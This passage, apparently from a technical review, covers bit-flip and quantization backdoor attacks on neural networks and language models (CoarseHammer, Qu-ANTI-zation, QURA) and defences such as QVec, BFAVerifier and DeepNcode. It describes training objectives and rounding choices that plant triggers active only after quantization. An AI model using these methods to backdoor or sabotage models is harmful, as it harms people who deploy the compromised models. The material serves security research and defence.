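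ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 partly recovered between flips, because training corrected some of the damage. ResNet-18 fell to chance accuracy in 92% of runs, and its average accuracy after 50 epochs was 16.4%. ResNet-50 fell to chance in 44% of runs and averaged 24.6%. This set-up favours the attacker in one respect, since an operator would probably notice the accuracy collapsing during training long before the fiftieth epoch.

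### Range restriction and a second network

Range restriction limits each layer's activations to values that occur in normal operation. It works well against the enormous values that bit flips cause in floating-point networks. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence of this kind, with limits set from a fifth of the training data. CoarseHammer's success rate did not change on any of the six classifiers. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the same as the int8 limits the network already had, and a damaged channel's activations stay within those.

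Stricter limits for every channel and operation reduced the share of runs in which ResNet-50 reached chance accuracy from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the share for the other five networks was still at least 96.8%.

The second defence, *DeepDyve*, runs a smaller network alongside the main one and repeats the main network's computation whenever the two disagree. Repeating the computation can correct a brief error, but an altered bias remains when the computation is repeated. After 20 flips in each network, *DeepDyve* raised an alarm for more than 96% of inputs, and the two networks agreed on only 1%, compared with 84% normally.

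The researchers count this as a failure because the defence cannot restore the correct answers. The defence would still alert an operator, who could then reload the model from an intact file.

### A test on a desktop computer

Abumandour and colleagues also ran the attack with Rowhammer on a desktop computer whose memory had the usual built-in protection. They tested five of the classifiers and all four language models, using 16 pages of memory with flippable cells. The table shows the median accuracy after the attack and the average number of flips that landed in the target tensors.

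| Network | Chance accuracy, % | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 11.2 | 78.0 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 95.9 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 96.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 50 | 85.4 | 52.8 | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 9.6 | 92.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25 | 60.4 | 25.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 56.5 | 25.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
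| Phi-4-Mini | 25 | 63.3 | 25.0 | 67.0 |

Chance accuracy for the CIFAR-10 networks is slightly above 10% because the 1,000 test images were not evenly divided among the classes. MobileNetV1 only detected whether a picture contained a person, so its chance accuracy is 50%.

ResNet-50's final accuracy was almost twice chance, but it had still lost most of its ability to classify. Stray flips outside the target tensors crashed the program in fewer than 3% of classifier runs and no language model runs.

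The evidence for int32 biases comes from simulated flips, although a physical flip would change the stored code in the same way. The desktop test does not directly confirm the arithmetic for these biases. Its victim program used PyTorch, so the physical flips changed floating-point values. The researchers also prioritized memory where flips would land in the most significant byte of a value, which holds a float's sign and most of its exponent.

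CoarseHammer also needs the high-precision tensors to be in ordinary memory, where Rowhammer can reach them. Some chips may keep such small arrays in on-chip memory instead. An overview figure by Rakin and colleagues in *T-BFA* shows biases and normalization parameters in on-chip memory, outside the memory they attacked.

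## Experiments on tampering before quantization

The attacks described so far change a network after its conversion to int8. An attacker can also act earlier, by preparing a floating-point network that behaves normally until the developer rounds its weights, or by interfering with the rounding. This attacker needs no flippable memory cells and can adjust every weight. However, ordinary rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step, so very small changes have to produce a large difference in behaviour.

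### Rounding cells

Rounding to the nearest code turns a whole interval of real weights into the same integer. With scale s, the weights that become code q lie between

s(q − ½) and s(q + ½)

This interval is the code's rounding cell. At the scale of 0.005 in the earlier example, the cell of code 63 runs from 0.3125 to 0.3175. Moving a weight within its cell changes the floating-point network but not the quantized one, as long as the layer's largest weight, and therefore the scale, stays the same. So two networks that behave differently in floating point can have identical int8 versions.

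Consider a neuron with four inputs and no bias that answers "yes" when its total is positive. An attacker has placed each weight just above the lower edge of a cell, so that all four increase when rounded:

| Weight | Divided by 0.005 | Code | Recovered weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1026 | 20.52 | 21 | 0.105 | +0.0024 |
| 0.0526 | 10.52 | 11 | 0.055 | +0.0024 |
| −0.0774 | −15.48 | −15 | −0.075 | +0.0024 |
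| −0.0824 | −16.48 | −16 | −0.08 | +0.0024 |

Suppose a trigger sets all four inputs to 10. The total is −0.046 before rounding and 0.05 after, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". For the ordinary inputs 3, 1, 0 and 1, the total only moves from 0.278 to 0.29, and the answer stays "yes". Neither testing the floating-point neuron with the trigger nor testing the rounded neuron with these ordinary inputs would reveal the tampering.

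Rounding errors rarely add up like this by accident, because some weights are rounded up and others down. One of ResNet-18's longest sums has 4,608 inputs. If every input is 1 and the scale is 0.005, random rounding errors would typically shift the total by about 0.1, but errors that all had the same sign could shift it by as much as 11.5. The attacker has to make the errors add up when the trigger is present and mostly cancel otherwise.

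### Training for two behaviours

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, showed how to train such a network. (Hong had also led the work on *Terminal Brain Damage*.) To create a quantization-conditioned backdoor, one that is inactive in full precision and active after quantization, their training program minimizes

L(f(x), y) + λ Σ [α L(f(xₜ), y) + β L(Q(xₜ), yₜ)]

f is the floating-point network and Q is its quantized version. x is an ordinary picture with the correct label y, xₜ is a picture with the trigger, and yₜ is the attacker's label. L is the loss for the stated label. The two terms with f train the floating-point network to label pictures correctly with or without the trigger. The term with Q trains the quantized network to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. The sum covers several bit widths, so one network can carry a backdoor for all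 of them. λ, α and β set the balance between these goals.

The method is a variant of quantization-aware training that gives the rounded network a different goal. Hong and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for another 50 epochs. The trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture. They also tried adding random noise to the weights of AlexNet, but quantization then lowered its accuracy by no more than about ten percentage points. The attack therefore needs rounding errors that point in chosen directions, as in the example above.

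The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, here the percentage of test pictures with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

| Network | Floating point | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.6 | 95.9 | 94.2 |
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

A tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures belong to the target class, so a success rate near 10% means the backdoor is essentially inactive. In floating point, the success rate was near 10% for every network except VGG16. The backdoor did little harm to normal accuracy, which was 93.3% for ResNet18 in floating point and 91.4% at 8 bits.

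Attacks of this kind are harder at 8 bits than at 4 because the steps between weights are finer. The difference was clearest for VGG16, whose backdoor worked at 4 bits but hardly at all at 8. When Hong and colleagues reduced β from 1 to 0.1 for ResNet18, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits but stayed at 100% at 4 bits. They also trained networks to mislabel one picture after quantization. MobileNetV2 did so in all ten attempts at 4 bits, but in only one at 8 bits.

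Yet 8-bit rounding was usually enough. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, the 8-bit success rate was 94.2% to 99.4% for the same four architectures. VGG16 had the highest rate, so its resistance on CIFAR-10 does not seem to come from the architecture alone.

The same kind of training can make a network useless after quantization. One ResNet18 scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 in floating point but 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A developer who tested the converted network would notice this at once, but damage to a single class is less obvious. In another ResNet18, accuracy on the target class fell from 98.9% to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other classes was 92.4%.

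The attacker also has to anticipate how the developer will choose the scales, because the scales determine where the cells begin and end. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to fail when quantized with one scale per layer, but it kept its 93.2% accuracy when they quantized it to 8 bits with one scale per channel. When they trained it for per-channel scales, it failed with either choice. An attacker should therefore probably train for per-channel scales, which Google now specifies for convolutions.

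### A backdoor activated by TensorFlow Lite

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, tested the idea on conversion software that developers use. Their main target was TensorFlow Lite, now LiteRT, with its full integer option, which converts weights and activations to int8. They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The backdoor had no effect in the floating-point networks. After the standard conversion, the networks gave the attacker's label to close to 100% of the pictures with the trigger. The attack also worked with PyTorch Mobile, which was still a test release at the time.

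Ma and colleagues found a single objective for both behaviours unstable in their experiments, although Hong and colleagues had reported high success rates with one. Ma and colleagues therefore split the training into two steps. First, they trained a network with an ordinary backdoor that was active in floating point. Then they trained the floating-point version to ignore the trigger while keeping the backdoor in the quantized version. The second step is possible because weights can move within their rounding cells without changing the codes.

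To keep the backdoor working after conversion, the training program had to run the int8 network repeatedly. On an ordinary computer, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data would have taken more than 83 hours for ResNet18. Ma and colleagues cut this to about two minutes by writing a program that imitates int8 arithmetic in floating point. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle to someone who can already train such a network.

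They reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that changing the software would not prevent it, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general. The attacker only needs to predict the output of a correctly working converter.

### Choosing which way to round

Whoever performs the quantization can plant a backdoor in an honestly trained network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, call their version of this attack QURA. It writes the conversion as

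ŵ = s × clip(⌊w/s⌋ + R)

where ⌊w/s⌋ is the next whole number below w/s, and R is 0 or 1. Honest software picks whichever value of R gives the nearer code. QURA can pick either. A weight of 0.3172, which is 63.44 steps, can become 63 or 64, so its error can approach a full step instead of half a step.

QURA first uses gradients to design a small trigger patch that already pushes the intact network towards the target label. It then works through the layers and calculates which rounding direction for each weight would strengthen the backdoor and which would best preserve accuracy. It fixes the direction for weights where the two agree. Where they conflict, it favours the backdoor for a small share of the weights (3% for image classifiers at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits), choosing those that help the backdoor most for the least harm to accuracy. It rounds the remaining weights to compensate, keeping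 each layer's output on ordinary pictures close to the original.

All this requires only the calibration pictures that developers routinely supply for quantization, such as 512 pictures for CIFAR-10. The results in the table are percentages. ViT is a classifier based on the transformer, the design used in most language models.

| Network | Dataset | Normal 8-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy with QURA | 8-bit attack success | 4-bit attack success |
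|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.10 | 88.94 | 35.10 | 87.77 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 53.40 | 20.48 | 95.25 | 78.48 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 91.13 | 90.49 | 61.31 | 99.87 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.70 | 41.07 | 98.53 | 89.89 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 97.53 | 97.21 | 99.22 | 99.99 |
| ViT | Tiny ImageNet | 73.73 | 74.72 | 98.13 | 99.96 |

Against an int8 ResNet-18, the attack was unreliable on CIFAR-10, where it worked on only about a third of the images, and easy to notice on Tiny ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by almost 33 percentage points. ViT was vulnerable at both bit widths. Chen and colleagues suggest that ViT and VGG-16 are easier targets because they have simpler structures and more weights per layer.

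Much of the attack's strength comes from designing the trigger for the network. On the 4-bit ResNet-18, the success rate was 87.77% with a designed trigger and 3.27% with a plain patch of the same size. The attacker could choose only rounding directions, which gave too little influence to make that network respond to an arbitrary pattern.

### Who has to be trusted

The attacks in this section exploit trust in different people. Unlike backdoors made by flipping bits, they don't require access to the finished device's memory.

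| Backdoor | Who can plant it | Network before quantization | Int8 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Supplier of the network | Backdoor active | Correctly rounded |
| Quantization-conditioned | Supplier of the network | Backdoor inactive | Correctly rounded |
| Rounding-guided | Whoever supplies or runs the quantization software | No backdoor | Some rounded the wrong way |

A developer who downloads a network and converts it with trustworthy software is exposed to a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Training the network in-house removes most of this risk, unless outsiders contribute to the training. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants who jointly trained an AlexNet by sending updates to a central server. Five malicious participants raised the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit version from 20% to 81%.

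Training a network in-house does not protect it against QURA. Chen and colleagues describe attackers who insert code into an open-source conversion tool, run a dishonest conversion service, or work as administrators for an honest one. The attacker does not need to see the network, because the inserted code calculates the gradients and rounding directions wherever the conversion runs.

However, a developer who keeps the floating-point network can simply compare its weights with those recovered from the quantized one, a check that Chen and colleagues also propose. With nearest rounding, no weight within the range should differ from its recovered value by more than half a step, so a larger difference shows that the software did not round to nearest. The check is not conclusive, because some legitimate tools round selected weights to the farther of the two adjacent codes to improve accuracy.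 It also cannot detect a quantization-conditioned backdoor, where every code is correct. Signing the file would not help either if the signer had planted the backdoor or signed a network that already contained it.

### Looking for a backdoor

Developers can also examine the network with a backdoor detector, but there may be nothing to find if they run it before quantization. Ma and colleagues ran four detectors on their floating-point networks, and none found the backdoor.

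Examining the quantized network can also miss a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) applied five detectors to two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs. Both had ordinary backdoors, which are active with or without quantization. The detectors succeeded in two of ten tests at full precision and in none at int8. The backdoors still worked on more than 99% of pictures.

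The drop from two detections to zero is weak evidence that quantization defeats detectors in general. Four of the five detectors failed on both networks even in full precision, so quantization could not make their results worse. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, succeeded on both networks in full precision and failed on both after quantization. Pandey and Ye used standard settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved detection.

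The details also suggest a different explanation for the failure, which is that Neural Cleanse's search stopped working at int8. For each label, Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for the smallest alteration that makes pictures receive that label, and it treats a label as suspicious if the alteration is unusually small. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the size was 215.6 for the attacker's label, compared with a median of 282.1. At int8, it was 27.9 for every label. Such identical values would be expected from a broken search, and Chen and colleagues note that current tools do not directly support gradient calculations for integer networks. Int8 conversion had hardly changed the networks themselves, since accuracy and attack success stayed the same to one decimal place.

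The 4-bit results support this explanation. Pandey and Ye rounded those weights more coarsely but calculated in floating point, and Neural Cleanse again found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%. Neural Cleanse might therefore find backdoors in int8 networks again if it ran on weights recovered by multiplying the int8 codes by their scales, but Pandey and Ye did not test this.

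Neural Cleanse can also detect rounding-guided backdoors. It flagged seven of the nine classifiers that Chen and colleagues had attacked with the basic version of QURA. After they changed how QURA generates its trigger, Neural Cleanse flagged none, so passing the test does not show that a network is safe.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences disturb the weights or the rounding without first checking for a backdoor. Hong and colleagues found that further training of the whole network worked best in their tests. Training ResNet18 on a small part of the original data reduced the attack's success rate at 8 bits to about 11%, close to that of a harmless network. Retraining only the last layer did not remove the attack. When they did this to adapt a network trained to fail after quantization to a new task, it scored about 74% in floating point but only 20% to 24% once quantized.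 Companies that reuse a public network's early layers may therefore inherit the attack.

A developer without suitable data cannot train the model further. Adding random noise to the weights is easier and pushes some of them into neighbouring cells, but the evidence on whether this works as a defence is mixed. Ma and colleagues recommend it as effective. Hong and colleagues found that noise about as large as the rounding errors left their backdoor almost intact.

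Two methods from 2024 change the conversion instead. EFRAP alters the rounding of the weights, and LAC corrects the shift that quantization causes in each layer's activations. In June 2026, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a third method, QVec, which adjusts the weights before conversion. It borrows from task arithmetic, the practice of editing a network's behaviour by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. QVec first quantizes the network once to measure the change δ = Q(W) − W. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

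W′ = W − αδ

In the example neuron, δ is +0.0024 for every weight. With α = 1, the first weight becomes 0.1026 − 0.0024 = 0.1002, which rounds to code 20 instead of 21. The other three codes also fall by one. The total with the trigger is now −0.15, so the answer is "no" again. A weight near the middle of its cell has a small δ and keeps its code. QVec thus reverses the rounding of the weights with the largest errors, the ones an attacker is likely to have placed near an edge.

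Yang and colleagues tested the defences on backdoors made with the method from *Qu-ANTI-zation*. The table gives 8-bit attack success in percent, with accuracy in brackets. The QVec results are for the version that allows accuracy to fall by at most 2% of its original value.

| Defence | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.69 (60.26) | 96.68 (86.44) | 97.48 (46.84) |
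| Random noise | 4.86 (59.21) | 34.60 (66.22) | 54.73 (46.81) |
| EFRAP | 6.81 (61.03) | 1.32 (88.28) | 1.83 (47.16) |
| LAC | 7.25 (61.04) | 1.32 (88.20) | 1.49 (48.52) |
| QVec | 1.54 (58.39) | 5.21 (90.26) | 1.53 (48.32) |

Noise was unreliable here too, which may explain why the earlier results conflict. The other three methods reduced attack success to a few percent, and none was best in every case. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a QVec setting that allowed a larger loss of accuracy lowered the 8-bit attack success rate from 98.24% to 0.14%.

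The QVec results may be somewhat optimistic. Yang and colleagues say the method needs no pictures with the trigger, but from the values of α that preserve accuracy, they choose the one with the lowest attack success. A real defender does not know the trigger and so could not measure attack success. For one type of attack on a 4-bit ResNet-18, no value of α met the stricter accuracy limit, so the method left the network unchanged. QVec also assumes that the conversion software is trustworthy, so it does not protect against QURA.

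The same paper covers language models, in which quantization can activate bad behaviour without a trigger. An attacked version of Gemma-2B, a small open model, inserted a chosen keyword into 92.9% of its answers after 8-bit conversion. QVec reduced this to 0.07%, the same rate as for the original model in full precision. For StarCoder-1B, a code-generating model, the share of secure outputs fell from 49% in full precision to 2.7% at 8 bits, and QVec raised it to 77%.

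### How large a change a backdoor needs

A proof that rounding cannot change a network's answers would make detection and removal unnecessary. In January 2026, Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculated the smallest change in the weights that can produce a given change in the output. For one layer and one input z, the smallest weight change that shifts the layer's totals by d has the size

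‖ΔW‖ = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. In the example neuron, the trigger gives an input of size 20, and the total has to rise by 0.046 to reach zero. A weight change of size 0.0023 is enough, and rounding supplies one of 0.0048. The formula also explains why a trigger that produces large activations is useful, since it reduces the change that the weights need.

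A second result covers changes to many layers at once. Let γ be the margin, the lead of the correct label's score over the next highest, and let K be a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Rounding can alter the label only if

γ ≤ √2 × K × ‖ΔW‖

Suppose the last layer has 512 inputs, all equal to 1, and a largest weight of 0.635. If only that layer is rounded, 8-bit rounding can overturn a margin of at most about 2.6, and 4-bit rounding can overturn a margin of at most about 46. For a picture with a margin of 5, 8-bit rounding could not change the predicted class, but 4-bit rounding might.

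Evans and Tanner conclude that compression below a certain threshold provably cannot activate such a backdoor. The threshold depends on the network, and the int8 format does not guarantee that rounding stays below it. The successful 8-bit attacks by Hong and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues show that rounding often exceeds it. Rounding every layer also gives the attacker much more freedom than rounding only the last one. Finally, applying the result to a picture requires knowing the margin for that picture, and a developer who has never seen the trigger can calculate the margin only for pictures without it.

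## Proofs and tests of protection

Random tests and failed attacks cannot show that a network is safe, because both leave almost all sets of bit flips untried. A proof has to cover every flip available to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, the first program to attempt such proofs for quantized networks. Its complete proofs are limited to networks about 90 times smaller than ResNet-18 and to attackers who alter a single weight or bias. Other defences, such as checksums, work on full-sized networks, but the evidence for them comes from experiments, which often assume an attacker who ignores the defence.

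### What a proof has to rule out

Each check concerns one network, one correct label and a region of inputs, such as every picture that differs from a particular handwritten digit by at most two brightness steps per pixel. The attacker may pick one parameter and flip up to n of its bits. The network passes if it still gives every input in the region the correct label, whichever parameter and bits the attacker picks.

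For K parameters of Q bits each, the number of possible attacks is

K × [C(Q,1) + C(Q,2) + … + C(Q,n)]

where C(Q,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of Q. With 8-bit parameters and up to four flips, that makes 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 attacks per parameter. The largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full has about 129,900 parameters, which gives 21 million attacks. Trying them one at a time would be slow, and no test could include every picture in a region.

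### Bounds for a range of weights

BFAVerifier first treats the attacked weight as an unknown number within a range, which Zhang and colleagues call a symbolic parameter. In the earlier example neuron, which has weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.1, the second weight has the code −50. Flipping one bit can turn it into −114, −58, −54, −52, −49, −34, −18 or 78. BFAVerifier groups these codes by sign. The negative codes correspond to weights from −0.57 to −0.09, and the only positive code corresponds to 0.39, so BFAVerifier needs two calculations instead of eight.

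The inputs can vary too. If the first lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between 2.9 and 3.1, the neuron has these limits:

| Attacked weight | Lowest total | Highest total | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 to −0.09 | −0.72 | 0.89 | 0 to 0.89 |
| 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.36 | 2.18 to 2.36 |

Suppose this output is the score of a wrong label and the correct label always scores 2.5. Then no single flip in this weight can change the decision, so BFAVerifier moves on to the next parameter.

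Deeper networks are harder to verify because ReLU bends at zero. BFAVerifier encloses the bend between straight lines, which keeps the calculation fast but makes the limits wider than the true range, and the extra width grows with each layer. When the limits for two scores overlap, the result is "unknown", because the network may be vulnerable or the limits may just be too wide. BFAVerifier then splits the weight's range and tries again. In the example, it would check −114 separately from the codes between −58 and −18.

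### An exact search for the rest

For parameters that are still "unknown", BFAVerifier writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. It replaces each remaining parameter w by

w′ = w + Σ (wⱼ − w) δⱼ

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the values that the permitted flips can produce, and each δⱼ is 0 or 1. Exactly one δ in the whole network may be 1, so the attacker alters one parameter. A commercial solver searches for a picture in the region and a flip that together give another label the highest score. Any such pair it finds is a real attack, and the network passes if the solver proves that none exists.

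For ReLU networks, the two steps together give the right answer whenever they finish, but they may not finish. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They stopped each check after an hour.

### What BFAVerifier proved

The first tests used small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues chose 20 pictures at random for each network, all of which the intact network labelled correctly. The table gives the results for 8-bit parameters, one flipped bit and unchanged pictures.

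| Hidden layers | Parameters | Pictures proved safe | Pictures with a harmful flip | Time for the bounds, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 neurons | 8,280 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 of 30 neurons | 26,620 | 11 | 9 | 104 |
| 3 of 50 neurons | 47,360 | 20 | 0 | 204 |
| 5 of 10 neurons | 8,500 | 0 | 20 | 47 |
| 5 of 30 neurons | 28,480 | 20 | 0 | 172 |
| 5 of 50 neurons | 52,460 | 0 | 20 | 352 |

BFAVerifier proved safety for 51 of the 120 pictures and found a harmful flip for the other 69. Zhang and colleagues write that it verified the absence of attacks in all 2,160 checks on small networks, but this means only that every check ended with a definite answer, which could be that a harmful flip exists. A flip counts as harmful here if it changes the label of just one picture.

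Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks seem more robust, but the largest network, in the last row of the table, failed on all 20 pictures. More than 99% of its parameters were safe, so a few very sensitive ones could account for all the failures.

Two larger networks, with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, did better. The following table combines their 8-bit results for up to one, two and four flipped bits. The figures in its last row follow from the published totals.

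| Change allowed per pixel | Checks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 120 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 120 | 65 | 6 | 49 |

Overall, BFAVerifier proved safety in 298 of 360 checks, or 83%. Calculating the bounds on one graphics processor took about 12 minutes per picture when the picture was fixed, and 34 minutes when each pixel could change by two steps. At 4 bits per parameter, it proved safety in 314 of 360 checks. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that weights with fewer bits are more robust, but the difference is small, and a 4-bit parameter has fewer bits for an attacker to flip.

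The results were much worse for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Zhang and colleagues used 8-bit networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They checked rules such as advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Of 165 checks, 14 ended in a proof, 133 in a harmful flip and 18 without an answer. Thirteen of the proofs were for one rule, which requires a "clear of conflict" message when the other aircraft is far away. The intact networks had obeyed the rule being checked in every case, so proof that a network behaves correctly is little evidence that it will still do so after one weight is altered.

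### How far this is from a ResNet

Size is the most obvious obstacle. ResNet-18 has about 98 times as many parameters as the average of the two larger MNIST networks. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, computing the bounds for a single fixed picture would take about 20 hours. It would really take much longer, because each calculation would also have to pass through a far larger network.

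Zhang and colleagues ran the first step on networks with up to 6 million parameters, but only for samples of at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. Across all the MNIST networks at 8 bits, it proved 99.03% of the sampled parameters safe against a single bit flip when the input picture was fixed. The whole set of 8-bit tests took 14.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 488.2 hours for checking every attack separately. However, one unsafe parameter is enough for an attack, so testing a sample cannot prove that a network is safe.

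Zhang and colleagues expect the bounds to become much looser for convolutional layers, because a single weight contributes to the output at thousands of positions. They explain how to extend the method to these layers but tested it only on fully connected ones.

The proofs' restriction to one altered parameter matters even more. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that Rowhammer tools typically cause only one flip. But Yao and colleagues flipped 13 chosen bits of an 8-bit VGG-16 in real memory, and the usual attacks on ImageNet ResNets change about a dozen weights. If two parameters could be altered, a proof for the network with 129,900 parameters would have to consider 8.4 billion pairs. The proofs also assume that biases have as many bits as weights, so they do not cover the 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer attacks.

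A more practical use of BFAVerifier is to find the parameters that need protection. If it verifies that 99.9% of the parameters are safe, a developer could guard only the remaining 0.1%. But this result applies only to the pictures checked, and another picture may add to the parameters that need guarding.

### Training networks to resist flips

Training can make each bit flip less harmful without adding computation during inference. For example, clipping the weights and training with random bit errors reduce the damage from random flips. Flips that an attacker chooses are harder to withstand, and Rakin, He and Fan's training against them failed.

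Binarization, which reduces every weight to one of two values, works better. In a layer with binarized weights of ±0.1, flipping a bit changes a weight by 0.2, twice its size. In an int8 layer whose typical weight is 0.1 and whose largest is 0.635, flipping a sign bit changes a weight by 0.64, more than six times the typical size. An attacker should therefore need several flips in the binarized layer to do as much damage as one flip in the int8 layer.

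He, Rakin and colleagues tested binarization as a defence in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020). The mean number of bit flips needed to ruin a ResNet-20 rose from 28 with 8-bit weights to 541 with binarized weights. *RA-BNN* (2021) calls binarization the most effective of the training defences known at the time.

This lowers normal accuracy, so the same researchers proposed a milder method called piece-wise clustering, which pulls the weights in each layer towards two values without forcing them to equal those values. According to *DeepNcode*, piece-wise clustering only doubled the number of flips needed against an 8-bit ResNet-20. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 92.16% to 91.01%.

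Both methods protect less well against attacks with a specific goal. Rakin and colleagues ran *T-BFA* against networks with each defence, trying to make them misclassify pictures from one class as another while keeping accuracy on the other classes. The attack succeeded on more than 97% of the pictures. It needed about twice as many flips against piece-wise clustering and five times as many against binarization, compared with the 19-fold increase in the earlier test. The attack on single pictures in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* also needed more flips against piece-wise clustering, but it succeeded every time.

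A newer result gives more reason to doubt that binarization protects a network. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that flipping three sign bits chosen by its search removed 60.71% of a binarized ResNet-18's accuracy, while five flips removed 90.35% and ten removed 96.50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 541 flips needed for a smaller network. Binarized networks often keep their first and last layers at higher precision, and flips there might explain the difference. Either way, 541 is the number of flips one search needed, and other attackers may need fewer.

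*RA-BNN* combines binarization with a larger network to recover accuracy. According to *DeepNcode*, *RA-BNN* claims a more than 125-fold improvement against progressive bit search. A network protected with *RA-BNN* must be retrained and takes up four times as much memory as an ordinary binarized one, making it comparable in size to a network with 2-bit to 6-bit weights.

These defences act on the weights at every stage after training, whether someone alters the file or the copy in memory. But they only raise the number of bit flips an attack needs, which hardly hinders an attacker who can rewrite the file. They also leave any 32-bit biases unchanged.

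### Storing weights in longer codewords

*DeepNcode* keeps the trained weights unchanged but stores each 8-bit code as a codeword of 12 to 14 bits. Only 256 of the possible bit patterns are valid, and any two valid ones differ in at least three or four bits. When two 8-bit codes differ only in their sign bit, the method gives them codewords that differ in especially many bits, since attackers flip sign bits most often.

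The 4-bit version is easier to follow. Each bit of a weight that is 1 contributes a fixed seven-bit pattern:

| Bit of the weight | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | 1111111 |
| Next bit | 1100101 |
| Next bit | 0010111 |
| Last bit | 1001011 |

To encode a weight, software combines the patterns position by position, writing 1 where an odd number of them have a 1. The code 5 is 0101, so it combines the second and last patterns into 0101110. The code −3 is 1101, so it combines those two with the sign bit's pattern to get 1010001. Changing 5 to −3 therefore takes seven flips, compared with one in two's complement.

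The next table gives the average number of flips for attacks on 8-bit networks, without protection and with 12-bit codewords.

| Attack | Network | Unprotected | 12-bit codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin all accuracy | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 19.0 | 222.7 |
| Ruin all accuracy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 104.5 | 1,040.1 |
| Change one picture's label | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 74.2 |
| Change one picture's label | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 46.6 | 557.0 |

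The increase is about ten- to twelvefold, with no retraining and no change in normal accuracy. The weights take up 50% more memory with 12-bit codewords and 75% more with 14-bit ones.

However, the researchers calculated the protected figures without attacking protected networks. They took the weight changes that attackers had chosen for ordinary networks and counted how many flips the same changes would take between codewords. An attacker who knows the encoding would choose different changes. In the 4-bit version, changing −1 to 7 takes seven flips, but changing −1 to 6 takes only three and does nearly the same damage. The guaranteed increase in flips is therefore much smaller than the average. With 12-bit codewords, an attacker has to make at least three flips for each changed weight, not twelve.

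The encoding is more convincing as a way to detect attacks. One or two flips in a codeword always produce an invalid pattern, so software that regularly decodes the weights can detect an attack in progress. *DeepNcode* assumes a speed of 0.31 flips per second, taken from an earlier Rowhammer attack, and concludes that the quickest attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 would take 23 seconds. That figure appears to come from multiplying the attack's 74 flips by the speed instead of dividing them by it. Dividing gives about four minutes, so the defender would have more time than the paper claims.

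Decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 takes about 37% as long as classifying one picture, and the researchers suggest doing it only once every 1,000 pictures. The program has to store the decoded weights between decodings, and if it stores them in ordinary memory, they are unprotected until the next decoding replaces them. The method also assumes that nobody tampers with the decoding software.

### Checksums, hashes and decoys

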